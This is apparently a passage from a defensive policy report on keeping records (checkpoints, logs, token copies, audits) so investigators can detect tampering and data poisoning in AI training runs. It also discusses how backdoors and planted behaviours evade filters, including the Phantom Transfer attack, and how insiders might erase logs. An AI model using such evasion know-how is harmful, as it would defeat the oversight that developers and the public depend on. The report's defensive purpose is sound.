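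How often to keep a full checkpoint depends partly on the cost of replay. Training usually takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so this run needs about 8.8 × 10²³ calculations. If each GPU does 400 trillion calculations per second and costs $2 per hour, the run costs about $1.2 million. Replaying 1,000 steps would cost about $2,400, and replaying 5,000 about $12,000. Keeping a checkpoint every 1,000 steps instead of every 5,000 costs about $81,000 more per year, so it saves money only if the company replays more than eight intervals a year.

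Wider intervals also weaken the evidence. An alteration lasting 200 steps fills 20% of a 1,000-step interval but only 4% of a 5,000-step one, which makes it harder to find with the memorisation and weight-distance tests. Longer replays may also drift further from the original run, and traces in the optimizer state have more time to fade.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a checkpoint every 1,000 steps until the model has passed its reviews, then thin them to one every 5,000. The company should also keep the checkpoints on either side of each restart, rollback, loss spike or unexplained change. It should write the thinning rule in advance and log each deletion, so that investigators can tell routine deletions from an attacker's clean-up. If 84 TB is too much, it can save the weights alone in a 16-bit format at 140 GB each. Investigators could still test these for memorised text or hidden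 behaviour, but couldn't use them to replay the training exactly.

The copy of the tokens is probably the most useful item in the table for the space it takes. It takes as much space as ten checkpoints, but without it investigators may never learn what an altered file contained. It has to be a copy of what the run read, since a second copy of the approved file wouldn't help. One way to ensure this is to let the loader read only from write-once storage. An attacker would then have to put an altered file in that storage before the run could use it, and couldn't delete it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage for training data, along with regular checks of the hashes.

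### How long to keep the records

With 30-day retention, the sign-in logs from the first 39 days of this run would expire before training finished. The company might not release the model for another few months, and a hidden behaviour might not appear until long after that.

The known delays in uncovering attacks vary a lot. Former colleagues of the suspect at ByteDance allege about four months of interference before they identified a suspect, while SolarWinds learned of its attack about ten months after the attackers first injected malicious code. In a hypothetical case from Banerjee and Aarne, a developer discovers a backdoor nine months after attackers start exploiting it. *Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection*, which Australia's cyber security agency published with US, British and other agencies in 2024, warns that discovery can take up to 18 months.

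These figures aren't enough to estimate how long tampering with a training run usually stays hidden. For example, suppose that half of all cases are discovered within nine months and that the chance of discovery stays the same from month to month. Logs kept for 30 days would still exist when the tampering was discovered in about 7% of cases, logs kept for six months in 37%, and logs kept for two years in 84%.

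It makes more sense to start the retention period when the model is retired than when each log entry is written. A company that takes three months to release the model, uses it for a year and allows six months for late discoveries would need to keep the earliest logs for almost two years. If it trains a successor on the model's output, it should keep them longer, because the successor might inherit a planted behaviour. Storage cost is no reason to delete the small records. The company can delete full checkpoints sooner if it keeps their hashes.

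### Who should hold the records

In many small teams, one engineer could change the training data, delete the log of the change and shorten the log's retention period. To prevent this, teams should not give anyone control over both training and the log store. The administrators of the identity system also need supervision, because they could give themselves access to both.

The training job shouldn't be able to turn off the logs that describe it. The storage server, scheduler and identity system can each send their own entries straight to the log store. Some records, such as the batch order, have to come from the training job itself, and for these the company can give the job a credential that lets it add entries but not change or delete them. A separate program should check that the step numbers are consecutive and alert someone outside the training team if any are missing.

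Changing the logging rules should require approval from two people in different departments. This might not stop an executive who can override security controls, so the company should also deposit hashes of its logs with someone its executives can't instruct, such as an outside auditor. One 32-byte Merkle root per hour, covering all the new log entries, would total only about 53 kilobytes over the run and reveal almost nothing about the model.

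The auditor could also hold an encrypted copy of the small records, which would preserve their contents as well as prove that nobody had changed them. But whoever controls the encryption key can make the records unreadable by deleting it. The company and the auditor should each keep a copy of the key where the other can't reach it.

The level of protection needed depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne propose three levels. The first is for attackers such as disgruntled employees and criminal groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million. The third is for states that can assign 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion to an operation lasting several years. Splitting control between administrators is a good defence against one dishonest employee, but an intelligence agency might recruit or hack two of the administrators.

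### Theft, privacy and slower research

Each full checkpoint is another copy of the model that someone could steal, and the last few dozen in this run would be almost as valuable as the finished model. A thief could copy just the weights of one checkpoint, in a 16-bit format, over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about 19 minutes. The risk of theft is the strongest reason to keep few full checkpoints, probably ahead of storage cost. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies of the training data in several distant locations, but doing the same with checkpoints would give thieves more places to attack.

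The records also contain personal data. Sign-in logs show when and where employees work, and a copy of the training text may include private information from the web. Write-once storage makes this text hard to delete when the law requires it. The company could encrypt each document with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the document. Investigators would then lose the text but could still check another copy against the hash if someone produced one. The company should also limit who can search the employee logs and record each search.

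The burden on research is harder to estimate. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their recommendations impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. If a second person had spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 9,582 code and data changes that ByteDance counted in three months, the reviews would have taken about 1,600 hours, or the full-time work of three people over those months. If expensive GPUs sat idle while researchers waited for approval, the delays could cost more than the reviews.

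A company can reduce the burden by applying the strictest rules only to the runs that produce released models and to the data and filters those runs use. Automatic logging shouldn't slow researchers down much, but approvals will. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the hard part is making forensic readiness cheap enough to be the default. They also point out that companies already need evidence about their models for mergers, lawsuits and supplier checks, so security isn't the only reason to pay for forensic readiness.

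### What IAPS and Forethought recommend

To protect every stage, Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping per-step records, logging each filter or other transformation applied to the data, and requiring several people to approve dataset changes and model releases. They would also divide knowledge of the data filters among separate teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that this might produce worse filters and leave too much power with the few people who do understand it.

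Under Forethought's "Plan A", a company prevents anyone from swapping a released model for another, audits the trained model, and tracks all the training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B leaves out the data tracking, and Plan C includes only the audits. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies were still at Plan C. It doesn't expect Plan B to be enough in the long run, but thinks companies are more likely than not to reach Plan A before data poisoning becomes a catastrophic risk, because AI could speed up the engineering.

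Data records are important in both proposals. They take up little of the storage budget, so the bottleneck that Banerjee and Aarne describe needn't delay Plan A. It is harder to connect every data source to the record, including synthetic text that a model generates during training.

A reviewer may fail to recognise poison even with records of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when given an exact description of the attack. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour appeared in the training data. In either case, comparing the files' hashes with an approved list could still expose an unauthorised file, unless someone had approved the poisoned file.

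### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

Government guidance covers parts of the ranked list. The 2024 event-logging guidance recommends collecting logs centrally, protecting them from alteration and deletion, and using consistent timestamps. The 2025 guidance on AI data security from the US National Security Agency and its partners recommends tracking where data comes from, checking its hashes and signing authorised revisions. A developer that followed both would have good records of its files and accounts but still need a batch record to connect them to particular training steps.

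The EU AI Act's binding rules on logs apply to "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let its users monitor its operation. Article 19, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise.

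Neither article applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in 2026, and the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

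Even then, the two articles probably won't require a log of the training run. The word "lifetime" could include training, but the purposes in Article 12 mostly concern a system in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* takes a broader practical view and connects the article to experiment tracking and data versioning, so that a developer can trace a system back to its datasets and reconstruct how it made the model. It also notes that the Act doesn't specify exactly what data to record. A company could follow the institute's advice and still miss the 200 altered steps if it recorded only the name of the approved dataset.

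The Act's text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entirely exempts models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose language model isn't automatically a high-risk system. Separate rules require its developer to document the training process, but this documentation is much less detailed than an event log.

The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep any data and documents the office needs to check compliance, for the systems it supervises. Such an order could stop further deletion once an investigation begins, but it can't bring back logs that have already expired. The office generally has five years from an infringement to impose a penalty, so a dispute could arise long after the six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed.

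### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a goal similar to the ranked list. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. One stated purpose is to make sure that nobody has manipulated its training. The goal was still open in the October 2026 update. Centralised records are easier to search, but they give an attacker a single target, so the company would need strong controls over who administers them.

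Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers from its production systems come from a particular set of weights. This check addresses the swapped models in Forethought's Plan A, but not tampering before the weights are final.

Anthropic used to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against the principles it sets for its model, Claude. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. *Previous goals* describes the aim as finding "egregious inconsistencies" that Claude itself could detect, so this result is weak evidence about carefully hidden poison. A sample would also be likely to miss a few hundred bad documents in a large dataset.

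Anthropic leaves some details out of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all its full-time employees. An insider may know more about the protections than an outside attacker. Forethought suggests that companies might need to restrict audit details that attackers could use to practise avoiding detection.

OpenAI has described its plans in more general terms. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the Hugging Face incident made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Live monitoring could catch an attack sooner, but it helps a later investigation only if the company keeps the monitoring records. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally.

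Developers of open models have published more about their checkpoints. K2-Horizon's were usually saved every 5,000 steps, which would take 84 TB for the 70-billion-parameter run. OPEN-1B's were saved every 100 steps, which would take 4,200 TB for the same run but was practical for OPEN-1B because the model was small.

### A rehearsal

A company can test its records by staging an incident. An authorised team makes a harmless change to a test run, such as replacing some ordinary documents with other ordinary documents for 200 steps, and then reverts it. Investigators who don't know what the team did try to reconstruct the change from the records alone.

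The team should first give an outside auditor a sealed description of the change. This prevents anyone from confusing the exercise with a real attack, and stops a real attacker from claiming afterwards that their change was part of the exercise. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using separate test systems for attacks on AI training, because a mistake in a real run could corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars. A small model is enough if its run uses the same storage, scheduler and logging as the runs for large models.

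The investigators should wait a realistic amount of time before starting, so that short-lived logs have expired. They should also receive some runs in which nothing happened and others with an innocent fault or an authorised change. For each run, they report whether anything changed, at which steps, under which account and with whose permission. The company records how often they are right and how long they take.

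Useful error rates require many runs. If investigators find the change in all ten altered runs, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they make no false accusations in ten clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 clean runs without a false accusation.

The exercise can also test the ranked list. Each group of investigators could work without a different record, such as the storage logs, the batch record, full checkpoints or gradient summaries. If the group without gradient summaries did as well as the others, the company could probably stop keeping them. If nobody could identify the altered steps without the batch record, the company should protect that record more carefully.

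Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. They would first give the attackers full access and knowledge of the defences, then reduce these advantages in later rounds. Forethought proposes similar exercises, but would keep the defenders' methods fixed and give the attackers more access until they succeed. Forethought's order seems better for a company with new logs, because a first round against attackers who controlled every log would probably only confirm that such attackers can win.

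Neither proposal describes a completed exercise in which investigators had to find a reverted change using a company's records. The closest published tests are narrower. Lamerton and Roger asked auditors to find planted loyalties in finished models, and Su and colleagues altered training intervals and checked whether replay detected them. Some developers may have rehearsed a full investigation in private.

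Eligible Receiver 97, cited by Banerjee and Aarne, is a precedent from ordinary computer security. In this classified US exercise, government hackers used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and contributed to the eventual creation of US Cyber Command.

One proposal is to classify the results of AI exercises and share only anonymised lessons among the participating companies. This would keep attackers from learning what investigators miss, but it would also leave courts and outside researchers without the error rates they need to judge the evidence. A company could publish its rates of detection and false accusation while keeping secret the details of the changes its investigators missed.
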